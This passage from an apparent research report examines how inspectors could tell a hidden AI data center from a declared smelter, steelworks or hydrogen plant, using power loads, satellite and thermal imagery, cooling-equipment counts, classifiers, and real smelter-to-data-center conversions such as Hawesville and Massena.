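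In late November, sources told Bloomberg that Stegra needed at least $2 billion more (Dagens PS, *Källor*, 2026). The Swedish government had an adviser start examining the company's finances on November 27 (Silva, *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra*, 2026). The hydrogen plant was still under construction in October, when a worker died there (Kallio, *Bodenin jättityömaalla sattui kuolemaan johtanut onnettomuus*, 2026).

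### Power lines but no steel

Nothing suggests that Stegra is building anything other than a steelworks. But a checker who knew only that Boden had new high-voltage lines, long halls and no steel production might wrongly suspect full substitution. A plant and its power connection are often completed years apart. Vattenfall Eldistribution's *Projekt Degerträsk* reports that in November 2025 the towers for Boden's lines were up and construction was in its final phase. EUROMETAL's *SSAB postpones Luleå mill amid power delays* reports that late grid work has pushed back the start of SSAB's planned Luleå mill by a year, to the end of 2029. Even a finished works can stand idle for years, as MMK Metalurji's furnace did from 2012 to 2021.

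In all these cases the load should also be low. A construction site needs a few megawatts, and testing one electrolyzer module at a time takes about 20 megawatts for a limited period. If an unfinished plant like Boden drew a steady 700 megawatts and it went to the electrolyzers, they would make more than 13 tonnes of hydrogen an hour with no iron plant to use it. The operator would have to burn or release the hydrogen, or explain where else the electricity was going. A 700-megawatt supply could run about 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so the checker should insist on a meter reading before accepting that the plant is merely behind schedule.

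Electricity contracts can't replace that reading. Stegra has agreed to buy 6 terawatt-hours from the energy company Uniper between 2027 and 2032, according to SteelOrbis' *Sweden’s Stegra secures long-term electricity access for plant in Boden* (2024). Stegra will also buy 2.25 terawatt-hours from Axpo over three years from 2027, as Håkansson reports in *Stegra signs electricity contract with Uniper and Axpo Nordic*. Together, the contracts average about 200 megawatts over the first three years. If the plant isn't ready, the company can usually resell the electricity, so the contracts may be fulfilled while the site uses very little.

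A partial start would need the same care. If Boden began with scrap alone, as Stegra intended in 2025, even the full 2.5 million tonnes a year would account for only about 140 megawatts. The iron plant, once running, would need about 3 million tonnes of ore a year, or more than 8,000 tonnes a day. Much of that could come by rail, since a new line has connected the site to Sweden's Ore Line since mid-2026, according to Railway News' *Softronic Locomotive Connects Stegra Plant to Ore Line* (2026). Even if ore and steel tonnages were known, the usual uncertainty about electrolyzer efficiency would leave nearly 100 megawatts in doubt at full output.

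Sweden also has unusually good records of whether an industrial project is real. Since December 2023, the national grid operator has considered how far along projects are when it allocates power, S&P Global reported. Vattenfall Eldistribution then refused Stegra power for a second phase, saying the company had not shown that the expansion was mature enough. Stegra disputed this and threatened to sue. An inspector elsewhere could ask for the same kind of evidence, such as equipment orders, financing and a dated construction plan. However, a government that controls both the factory and the grid company could produce all of it.

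If a project fails altogether, its power may go to someone else. A Chinese company planned a factory for anodes near Timrå, farther south in Sweden, but never built it. Nohrstedt (2026) reports in *Efter stoppade anodfabriken* that the landowner now hopes one of the world's largest AI data centers will use the electricity instead. That plan is public, but where plans are not, a checker should keep a canceled factory on the list for as long as it has a power connection.

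## Telling computing from heavy industry in satellite images

A satellite image quickly shows whether a declared factory is still an empty field. Once the site has finished halls and a full-size substation, it is harder to identify, because a data center has those too. The differences are in the equipment around the buildings, the materials in the yards and the traffic at the gate.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units stand beside the halls or on their roofs and look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators are plainer boxes in long rows, sometimes with exhaust stacks. In the guide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the fans distinguish cooling units from generators,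 which have none. A huge building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

This list works less well at a declared smelter, which has a large substation whether it uses the power for smelting or computing. Long rows of diesel generators are a better clue, because smelters don't run potlines on diesel and have no reason to keep so many. But a lack of generators proves little, because the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup power for much less than their full load. The remaining clues are the cooling and the things that a factory needs and a data center doesn't.

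| | AI data center | Aluminum smelter | Scrap-based steelworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main buildings | Large halls with flat, often white roofs | Parallel potrooms, often close to a kilometer long, with roof vents | A tall furnace hall, a caster and usually a rolling mill |
| Cooling | Chillers or cooling towers sized for the site's whole load | A little, mostly for the casthouse and rectifiers | Some cooling towers for the furnace and caster |
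| Backup generators | Often dozens, in rows | A few | A few |
| Stacks and ducts | Exhausts of generators or gas turbines | Ducts from the potrooms to scrubbers and stacks | Wide ducts from the furnace hall to filter houses |
| Stockpiles | None | Alumina silos, anodes, ingots | Scrap, slag, finished steel |
| Normal traffic | Staff cars and a few trucks | Alumina in, metal out | Scrap in, steel out |

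One image can't show that traffic has stopped. Suppose an alumina train reaches the 500-megawatt smelter every second day, at no fixed hour, and takes 12 hours to unload. A single image then has a one-in-four chance of showing the train. If the smelter is working, there is only about a 6 percent chance that the siding will be empty in all of ten images taken on different dates. An analyst who finds it empty in all ten should ask for the railway's records.

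### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI counts cooling units because companies often don't publish how much power a site uses, and cooling is a good clue to it, as its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans and the floor space of each unit. Counting fans takes very sharp images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas turn that into power:

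power of the computers = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = power of the computers × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the units also have to remove. The peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to computer power, normally 1.2 or 1.4, as given earlier.

At one building of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using a model, it estimated the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

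Most estimates are less exact. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. But where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it. These checks slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the analysts had tuned it using the same reference sites.

Mistaking the type of cooling equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. At a smelter, analysts might not have caught the mistake, because they wouldn't know how big a hidden data center should be. Amazon's standard design is also a problem because it can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside,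 though Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

If a data center fully replaced the plant, its cooling should still be hard to overlook. The 121 chillers at Colossus 2 could handle about 200 megawatts, so a data center drawing 500 megawatts would need 200 to 300 of them. Cooling towers are much larger, and at Omaha's 30 megawatts per tower, fewer than 20 could serve the whole site. Two could serve a data center that took a tenth of the power, and two cooling towers are not unusual at a large plant. Even among American commercial buildings of more than 18,500 square meters, 43 percent have at least one, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

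The analyst can still compare the cooling towers' capacity with what the declared process needs. Cooling 857 tonnes of aluminum a day from casting to room temperature means removing about 11 megawatts of heat, and the rectifiers of a 500-megawatt smelter might lose another 5 to 10. If the smelter had cooling for 70 megawatts, the operator should have to explain the excess. A captive coal-fired station makes this comparison much harder, because it may need to shed 600 megawatts of heat to generate 500 of electricity. The analyst then has to work out which towers belong to the power station, and older images may help.

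### How much of the world Epoch AI covers

Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its list covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. When the list began in November 2025, with 13 American sites, Epoch AI put the share at about 15 percent. The project concentrates on large, recent sites and does not try to list everything, so neither figure is a detection rate. The list probably misses many data centers below 100 megawatts.

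The project also usually learns of a data center from news reports, company statements or other databases, and only then looks for the buildings in satellite images. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Epoch AI knew that some of the sites were in Madison County, so it searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

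*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar process, in which researchers started from vendors' records and confirmed each site by its standardized design and campus layout. This helps with companies that repeatedly build the same design in the open, but it would help less with a single data center inside another company's factory.

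### Horinger

Epoch AI has used the method on Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China. It updated its estimate on November 6, 2026, using satellite images, the cooling model, company statements and what it knows about Huawei's chips. Builders started clearing land in three zones in October 2023, but only two of the zones later got cooling on the scale that AI needs.

To judge when each building started operating, the analysts looked for colored smears on the cooling-tower fans. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so only a turning fan leaves colored smears. Building 1 had them in June 2025, and water vapor was visible above some of its towers the following March. Building 4 had towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May 2026, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Another building was running by August, which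 brought the total to 170 megawatts for the computers alone. Epoch AI expected a fourth operating building to raise that to 216 megawatts in late December.

Moving fans and vapor show that the cooling equipment is running and not just installed, but they don't show what it is cooling or how hard it is working. The estimate for each building still jumps to full capacity as soon as the building seems to be operating. Because construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony, the site is evidence that analysts can measure a Chinese data center from above, but not that they could find one.

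The dated observations have a gap of nearly nine months, from June 2025 to March 2026. An agreement would need more frequent images, since the company that built Colossus filled its factory building in 122 days. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Monthly images of the about 200 smelters that could explain a 100-megawatt load would cost roughly half a million to ten million dollars a year, which is not much for a treaty.

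### Ajman

Analysts can also use satellite images to check an owner's claims about construction. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with satellite images. A free image from the day before the announcement, with 10-meter pixels, showed disturbed earth, consistent with the claim. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for an initial phase.

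Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and press releases are often optimistic. An analyst can make the same comparison for a smelter or steelworks that is behind schedule, as Stegra's plant is. Construction images remain useful after the building is finished, because they show the floor before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists thinks they could reveal how many rows of racks a data hall will hold. In a new potroom, the analyst would instead expect long rows of supports for the cells. Old images can't show what is inside a building that someone converted later.

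### A factory that became a data center

Colossus, in Memphis, is the best-known AI data center in a former factory. The Federation of American Scientists used an image from October 2025 to show how an analyst would identify its parts. The main hall has a flat white roof and might not be recognizable on its own. The cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, gas turbines, backup generators and three substations around it were much better clues.

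The electricity supply had changed most. An existing substation provided 8 megawatts, and a new one added 142. A third substation was about the same size as the second, so the analyst inferred that it would supply roughly 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. The inference was sound, but it depended on the utility having published the second substation's capacity. The estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with an expected 300.

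A converted smelter would show fewer changes, since its power connection is already large enough. But it has far too little cooling, so most of the chillers or towers would have to be new. An analyst watching a smelter should therefore pay most attention to new cooling equipment, especially if alumina deliveries fall at the same time.

It is unclear how soon outsiders could spot such a conversion, because the company and local officials announced Colossus in June 2024, so nobody had to discover it. The utility published a map of the planned power supply on July 9, but the map used a satellite image from April 2023, well before the conversion, that showed only the old factory.

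The company was less open about its turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the available permits covered 15 temporary units. Aerial photographs taken on March 31, 2025, nearly nine months after the utility published its map, showed 35. Local residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and 12 were visible that October. Satellite images could have given the same count, but the public learned of the extra turbines only through a specially commissioned flight. Some may have arrived shortly before the flight, so the delay in exposing them could have been much less than nine months. Still, Colossus was already one of the most closely watched data centers in the world, and a remote smelter would get far less attention.

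### Heat

Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, which ordinary photographs rarely do. Molten metal stands out best in shortwave infrared, at wavelengths around 1.6 micrometers. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, a square meter of liquid steel at 1,600°C emits more than ten billion times as much of this light as a square meter of roof at 47°C. At 11 micrometers, a typical wavelength for measuring surface temperature, the ratio is only about 60. Shortwave images taken at night can therefore reveal a small patch of molten slag even when each pixel covers a very large area. They don't show a data center's cooling equipment, which gives off heat at a few tens of degrees Celsius.

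VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites, passes over every night and has pixels about 750 meters across in this part of the spectrum. The Nightfire data product uses VIIRS readings to estimate the temperature and size of hot sources such as gas flares. Firefighters use the same kind of sensor because it can find abnormally hot surfaces in the dark and through dense smoke, as *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) explains.

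Steelworks are good targets for satellite heat detection because they often handle molten slag in the open. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions plant by plant, has used satellite heat readings to judge how busy some of them are. One night is not enough to show that a furnace is idle. If molten slag is in the open for 10 minutes of every 50-minute batch, a single pass has a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Over ten clear nights, the chance of detecting it at least once is about 90 percent, provided the furnace was working on all of them. A 750-meter pixel also can't separate a furnace from a gas flare next to it.

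Shortwave sensors detect aluminum smelters poorly because a crust, hoods and a roof cover the bath, which is at about 960°C. A smelter with no visible hot spots may therefore still be running. Most of its waste heat leaves through the roof as warm air, which makes it more like a data center than a steelworks. The cells of a 500-megawatt smelter release about 240 megawatts of heat, roughly half as much as a data center that draws the same power.

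Working potrooms are warm along their whole length, while a data center releases most of its heat at the chillers or cooling towers. Landsat satellites measure surface temperature with pixels about 100 meters across. If a potroom roof 30 meters wide were 10°C warmer than the ground beside it, the pixels it crossed would read about 3°C warmer. Landsat can detect that difference, but a sunlit roof and bare soil may differ by as much without any industrial heat. It is safer to compare images of the same smelter before and after a reported shutdown.

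With sharper thermal images, analysts should be able to tell a potroom from a row of chillers. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with 3.5-meter pixels that can show which chillers and substation units are under load, and gives a Bitcoin mine in Texas as an example. The company launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects images this sharp to show useful detail at data centers but leaves testing them to future research.

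SatVu sells the images, and its article gives no error rates. The company also promises monitoring regardless of weather, which is hard to believe. Clouds absorb thermal radiation from the ground, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud tops instead (*Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*, 2026). Evaporative cooling towers may also be hard to detect in thermal images, because they release much of their heat as water vapor and may not look especially warm.

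Warm chillers next to cold potrooms would be strong evidence that computing had fully replaced smelting. At a site that did both, the chillers and potrooms would all be warm, and the analyst would have to show that the chillers were removing more heat than the smelter's own equipment could produce.

### What classifiers have and have not shown

Checking a whole country by eye takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier comes closest to what a verification agency would want. It detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten list the four it missed as 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample contained no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

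For a site the size of a smelter, the false alarm rate matters more than the hit rate, because a program that labeled every large building a data center would also have a perfect hit rate. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites the sample contained, how often the classifier mistook something else for a data center, or whether it was tested on any factories. Its success above 10 megawatts is encouraging but doesn't show that it could tell a data center from a smelter.

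*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that is public in full. It contains 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure on seven continents, with 10-meter pixels. On data centers, the best model had an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 77.6 percent. If the two were equally common, the model would have missed about 22 percent of the data centers, and about 22 percent of the sites it labeled as data centers would have been something else.

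That is a good result for such coarse images, which can't show individual chillers. But the other categories were places like airports, solar farms and wastewater plants, and none was a factory. Each image was also only 600 meters on a side, shorter than the example smelter's potrooms. The best scores for distinguishing types of substation were below 40 percent, partly because the labels came from volunteers' maps and many were ambiguous.

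In *Aperture*, Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026) collected sharper images of 800 sites in the United States, India and China and had AI models sort them into six types. These included iron and steel plants, oil refineries and coal-fired power stations, but not data centers or aluminum smelters. Their method scored 80 percent with an open model and 96 percent with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. So good software can often recognize a steelworks, at least when it has only five other types to choose from.

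In one experiment, Mondal and colleagues digitally erased three typical parts from images of each type of plant and measured how far the score for the correct type fell. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.43 on average but by only 0.06 for steelworks. The model still classified the site as a steelworks, presumably because of its general appearance. The test was small, with 15 images of each type, but it suggests that such a classifier, if used to check an industrial cover story, might also go on recognizing a steelworks or smelter that had stopped production.

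No published test seems to have measured how often software or trained analysts mistake a smelter, electrolysis plant or steelworks for a data center, or the reverse, or how much computing could stand beside a working plant before someone noticed it in an image. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centers largely conceptual so far, partly because they are hard to distinguish systematically from other industrial sites. A useful test would include working factories, idle factories and declared data centers next to factories, and would report false alarms separately for each industry. Since a state might try to make the software misclassify a site, inspectors should never accept the software's label as proof.

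An agency could check the largest loads without a classifier. About 90 smelters in the world are big enough to explain a steady load of 500 megawatts, so a few analysts could study each one by hand and keep a file of dated images for it.

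## Where data centers have taken over or shared smelter sites

Some smelter sites already openly host computing operations. Companies in the United States have bought closed smelters for their power connections, and bitcoin miners in Norway and Siberia have set up close to working metal plants. Inspectors should know these cases well, because an open conversion leaves records that a secret one would lack.

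How much a case matters depends on what the smelter and the data center share. If they share a site or a substation, one could draw power that the owner has declared for the other. If they share only a regional grid, the smelter doesn't explain the data center's load. In most cases, the smelter closes and the data center takes over its land and power connection, so the two never run at the same time.

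### Closed American smelters

Bell's *From smelters to servers* traces the history of the idle American sites owned by the aluminum company Alcoa. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, described its conversion of the Hawesville smelter in an August 2026 filing with the Kentucky government. The table combines figures from both with company announcements and press reports.

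| Site | Smelting stopped | Sale | Power for computing | What the new user took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 2022 | February 2026, $200 million | 482 MW | Land, substation and power lines |
| Massena East, New York | 2014 | Agreed October 2026, up to $315 million | 435 MW available, 635 MW planned | Power connection and part of the old plant |
| Rockdale, Texas | 2008, closed for good in 2017 | 2021, $240 million | About 700 MW, mostly for bitcoin | Land and power connection |
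| Eastalco, Maryland | 2005, closed for good in 2010 | June 2021, $100 million | About 1,000 MW or more planned | Cleared land near large power lines |

Century Aluminum closed its Hawesville smelter, which had run since 1969, citing the energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Plautz, *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*, 2026). TeraWulf bought the site on February 2, 2026, and in July announced a 20-year lease to the AI company Anthropic worth $19 billion (Skibell, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, 2026). The first computers should start in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *TeraWulf与Anthropic签署20年AI数据中心租约，合同收入约190亿美元*. The conversion should therefore take about two years from the sale.

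Little of the smelter will remain. TeraWulf was demolishing parts of it in August and is building new halls on the same ground, so satellite images should show the change clearly. The valuable part was the power connection, with five 161-kilovolt lines and a substation that was still live. At 1,000 amperes each, those lines would carry about 1,400 megawatts, nearly three times the 482 megawatts that the smelter used and that TeraWulf has now contracted for. An estimate based on the lines alone would therefore have greatly overstated the load of both users.

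TeraWulf told regulators that the buildings would hold about 370 megawatts of computers, while the lease is for 401 megawatts. Either figure fits a 482-megawatt supply, which is 1.3 times the first and 1.2 times the second, both within the range Epoch AI uses. With recent Nvidia chips, the buildings would hold 440,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents.

The smelter employed more than 600 people. TeraWulf expects to employ 95, and its tenant may add about as many. TeraWulf also promises no round-the-clock truck traffic and a closed cooling system without evaporative towers. The company is seeking approval and has reason to present its project favorably, but a site that no longer handles alumina and metal should need fewer workers and trucks. The smelter's water use is less useful for comparison because, at 550,000 gallons (about 2,100 cubic meters) a day, it was less than half of what the industry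 average would suggest for a smelter of its size.

All of this was easy to find out. TeraWulf announced the purchase immediately and held a public meeting 22 days later, with about 200 people attending. The power contract went to the state's utility regulator, and the regulator's staff and the attorney general sent written questions that company officials had to answer under oath.

According to TeraWulf, the smelter's closure has cost Big Rivers, the cooperative that supplied it, about $40 million in transmission revenue, or roughly $10 million a year. TeraWulf will pay about the same annual amount for that capacity. If Big Rivers' accounts confirm the loss, that is good evidence that the site stopped drawing power. If a large smelter closes and its utility loses no revenue, a checker should ask who is using the connection.

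The regional electricity market still lists the delivery point as "BREC.Century", after a company that no longer owns the site. Outdated labels like this are probably common and are no sign of deception, but they mean that a grid operator's customer list can show a smelter where there is now a data center.

### Computers inside an old smelter

Massena East, on the St. Lawrence River, is the closest real parallel to full substitution, because the computers run inside the old plant. Bitcoin miners have used part of it since 2018, according to ifeng's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026) dates the operation to 2017 and says it has since more than quadrupled. Elsewhere in the plant, conveyors, pipes and a rusting water tower have stood idle for over a decade. Someone looking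 from above could easily mistake the site for an idle smelter.

The site's existing facilities can supply up to 435 megawatts. NYDIG, a bitcoin company, has asked for 200 more and wants to turn the whole site into a 635-megawatt data center. The last two potlines, which Alcoa closed in 2014, could make 84,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, which takes about 134 megawatts. A third line of similar size, closed the year before, brings the total to about 200. The existing supply is therefore more than twice what the smelter would have needed, and a checker who estimated it from the smelter's aluminum production would get too low a figure.

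Cooling is also harder to judge at a Bitcoin mine, because many mines use fans to blow outside air through the racks and have no chillers to count. Bitcoin chips can't train AI models, so NYDIG would have to replace the machines and add liquid cooling to do so. New rows of chillers or dry coolers beside the old potrooms would be a good sign that the conversion had begun.

The plan became public through local politics. In September 2026 the town board voted 3–2 against a six-month pause on data centers, after more than an hour of public comment in a room too small for everyone who came. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that in July the governor had already paused permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) says the state's pause froze the Massena project. The governor's order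 covers construction and expansion, so the existing mine can presumably keep running.

It is less clear who will own the site. In April, Alcoa's chief executive said it was close to a deal with NYDIG, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026). Alcoa announced the sale of part of the site in October but did not name the buyer. The landowner, the operator and the owner of the chips may be three different companies, so an agreement should require the name of whoever holds the electricity account.

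Massena also has a working smelter several kilometers from the closed one, and the two are easy to confuse. Alcoa (2025) announced a ten-year contract for 240 megawatts for its "Massena Operations", starting in April 2026. Both plants have relied on hydropower from the same dam. An analyst who matched the contract to the wrong plant might conclude that the bitcoin mine shared a site with live potlines, or that the closed smelter was still making metal. A declaration therefore needs to include a site's coordinates and meter numbers as well as its name.

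### Faster and slower conversions

Bitcoin miners moved into Rockdale soon after Alcoa gave up on restarting the smelter, and Riot Platforms came to run one of the country's largest bitcoin mines there. In January 2026 Riot bought the 200 acres under its mine and signed a ten-year lease with the chipmaker AMD. Riot expected to have the first 25 megawatts ready by May, and AMD could expand to 200 megawatts, enough to power recent Nvidia hardware equivalent to about 240,000 H100s.

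Riot's 25-megawatt project is small, but its schedule of about four months is worrying because yearly satellite images could easily miss such a quick change, though monthly ones might catch it. The work at Hawesville takes two years because it includes demolition and new buildings. Riot already had a building with power and could refit it, much as the owner of Colossus did with its factory in Memphis.

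The conversion of the Eastalco site was much slower. Alcoa cleaned up and graded the 2,100-acre property before selling it to a venture of the developer Quantum Loophole and the investment firm TPG. Quantum Loophole planned a campus for several data centers, designed to protect views and make the buildings less visible from public roads, according to Penn Biz Report. Honest developers often screen buildings to please neighbors, so a row of trees or an earth bank is not suspicious in itself.

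Eastalco drew far more attention over backup power. In 2023 one of its tenants, Aligned Data Centers, asked Maryland's utility regulator to let it install 168 diesel generators, totaling about 500 megawatts. The regulator refused most of the request, and the dispute reached the state legislature. An application like this reveals what kind of site it is and roughly how large.

Even when a data center is openly declared, checkers may have to wait for important figures about it. Google planned new data centers on the land of a former smelter at The Dalles, Oregon. The city went to court to keep the company's water use secret and released the figures only in December 2022, after more than a year, under a settlement.

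### Paducah

The largest old electrical load now up for reuse belonged to the uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, the same kind of site that Reeves was looking for in the Urals. The plant shut down in 2013. It once used more than 3 gigawatts, according to AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a 1.8-gigawatt data center there. The department had announced a similar project at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio in March.

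Paducah's mayor says the old power infrastructure is still available. But the project also includes 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation, 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage and upgrades to the transmission network, with completion expected in 2031 (ABC News, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, 2026). Even where a closed plant's grid connection survives, the power stations that once served it may have closed, or other customers may have taken their output. For a closed site, a checker should establish both what the lines can carry and which generators could still supply them.

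### Data centers near working plants

Iceland and Norway have aluminum smelters, data centers and cheap renewable power, but most of the data centers are not next to smelters. Smelters use about two-thirds of Iceland's electricity, so almost any data center there shares a grid with one, even if it is on the other side of the country.

The best-known Icelandic data centers are near Keflavik, where Verne opened one in 2012 on a former NATO base. The area has no working smelter. Century's Icelandic subsidiary began building one at Helguvik, a few kilometers away, in 2008, but could not secure enough power and never made any metal. The first plan was for 250,000 tonnes a year, which would have required about 400 megawatts. An analyst relying on old announcements might assume the smelter was operating and attribute a data center's power use to it.

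Rio Tinto owns a working aluminum smelter at Straumsvik, just outside Reykjavik. The company atNorth runs a declared data center on a separate site in an industrial district nearby. The smelter makes about 210,000 tonnes a year and needs around 340 megawatts, many times the data center's load.

None of the three Norwegian places that often come up in this connection has a working aluminum smelter:

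- **Glomfjord** has a data center of about 30 megawatts, run by the computing company Nscale, in an industrial area built around hydropower. The chemical company Norsk Hydro made hydrogen for fertilizer there by electrolysis until the early 1990s.
- **Rjukan** has a data center run by Green Mountain. Norsk Hydro's electrolysis plant at nearby Vemork, famous for its heavy water, closed in 1971.
- **Narvik** is the site of a 230-megawatt AI data center that Nscale and the industrial group Aker announced in July 2025. Aker had earlier planned to make ammonia from electrolytic hydrogen in the area.

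Narvik resembles the abandoned anode factory project near Timrå, since in both places a data center is replacing a planned plant that was never built. An analyst using a list of proposed electrolysis plants from a few years ago could wrongly conclude that Narvik's new power lines were meant for one of them.

Mo i Rana is a better Norwegian example of a shared site. In 2018 the bitcoin company Bitfury opened a data center there, in an industrial park that also contains a steelworks with an arc furnace. Bitfury expected the data center to use 350 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 40 megawatts. If a park like this has its own internal grid, the meter at its connection to the outside grid may record only the tenants' combined electricity use. An inspector would need a list of tenants and a separate meter for each.

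In Russia, the hosting company BitRiver opened a bitcoin data center of about 100 megawatts at Bratsk, near the smelter whose alumina trains the CIA counted. Both benefit from the city's hydroelectric dam, but an inspector would need the local wiring diagram to tell whether they share a substation. The site was never secret, since BitRiver advertised it to customers abroad. The data center's capacity is less than 6 percent of the power the smelter used in the early 1980s, which is well within the range by which genuine smelters differ in efficiency.

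There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI data center inside a Chinese smelter or on its substation. Huawei's site at Horinger shares the western Inner Mongolian grid with smelters around Baotou, but that grid covers a vast area. The lack of a known case is weak evidence about whether one exists, because China has built a lot of computing capacity in provinces that also smelt aluminum, and local power arrangements there get much less public scrutiny than the contract at Hawesville did.

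### Why the power goes to computers

A data center can pay far more for electricity than a smelter can. A center at SAFE, an American energy policy group, estimates that a new American smelter would need a price of about $40 per megawatt-hour for decades to compete worldwide, while a data center can still operate at about $115 (reported by ifeng). Alcoa's chief financial officer said in December 2025 that the company looks for $30 to $40 and that data centers pay more than $100 (S&P Global (2026)).

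The report's example 500-megawatt smelter would spend about $175 million a year on electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour and $504 million at $115. Its electricity cost per tonne of aluminum would rise from $560 to $1,610, with alumina and labor as additional costs.

Anthropic's lease suggests why an AI company can afford the same price. The rent is $19 billion over 20 years, or $950 million a year if spread evenly. If Hawesville drew its full 482 megawatts all the time, that would be about $225 per megawatt-hour, not including electricity. TeraWulf also expects Anthropic to spend about $10 billion on computers, on top of the $3.5 to $4 billion for buildings and permanent equipment. Paying $200 million for a site with a working connection is only about 1.5 percent of such a budget.

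Grid connections are also scarce. Plautz cites a forecast that data centers will add about 90 gigawatts of American demand by 2030, three times as much as industry and manufacturing will add. Century announced plans for a new smelter in March 2024 and still had no final power agreement in January 2026. TeraWulf's chief strategy officer says sites with existing electrical equipment and power available soon are becoming rarer. A closed smelter's grid connection is therefore often worth more to a data center developer than to another metal producer.

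The $40 figure, however, applies to a new plant that has to recover its costs over decades. Existing smelters can survive much higher power prices while tariffs last. In January 2026, American buyers were paying 96.8 cents a pound on top of the world aluminum price, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, mostly because of tariffs. The increase is about $1,600 a tonne, enough to cover about $110 more per megawatt-hour of electricity. Alcoa is even investing about $60 million in the anode furnace at its working Massena plant.

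The price of electricity can still be a useful clue for a checker. If a declared smelter pays $100 per megawatt-hour for several years, has no tariff protection or subsidy, and reports normal production, it should be losing a great deal of money, and a checker should ask why it stays open. This test works best where companies publish accounts and buy power from an independent seller. It works poorly where the state owns both the smelter and the power supplier, or where a captive power station supplies the smelter at a price that exists only in the company's books.

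The same economics would not restrain a government that wanted a secret data center badly enough. It could afford the electricity at either price.

### Which smelters to check first

Of the 25 smelters running in the United States in 2000, only four still are. At least four of the other 21, or about one in five, have become data centers or bitcoin mines, or are on the way to becoming data centers. Finding computers at an old smelter is therefore ordinary, and finding them several kilometers from a working one is even more so. Nobody seems to have caught a company or government passing off a data center as a smelter, so these cases can't be compared with real cheating. Treating every shared location as suspicious would waste most of an inspector's time.

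The better place to start is a smelter that has closed or cut production but still draws a lot of power. A fully idle plant might need a few megawatts for lights, pumps, security and perhaps some remelting in the casthouse. If it draws 100 megawatts, the owner should be able to name the new user. The owner may be preparing to restart the potlines, but then the load should rise as cells come back into service, and the plant should be producing metal within weeks.

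A partial shutdown allows a similar check. In October 2025 an electrical failure at Century's Grundartangi smelter in Iceland stopped about two-thirds of its production. The plant can make about 320,000 tonnes a year, so its load should have fallen by about 340 megawatts. When a smelter reports a cut like this, its power company should be selling much less electricity or selling the unused power to other customers.

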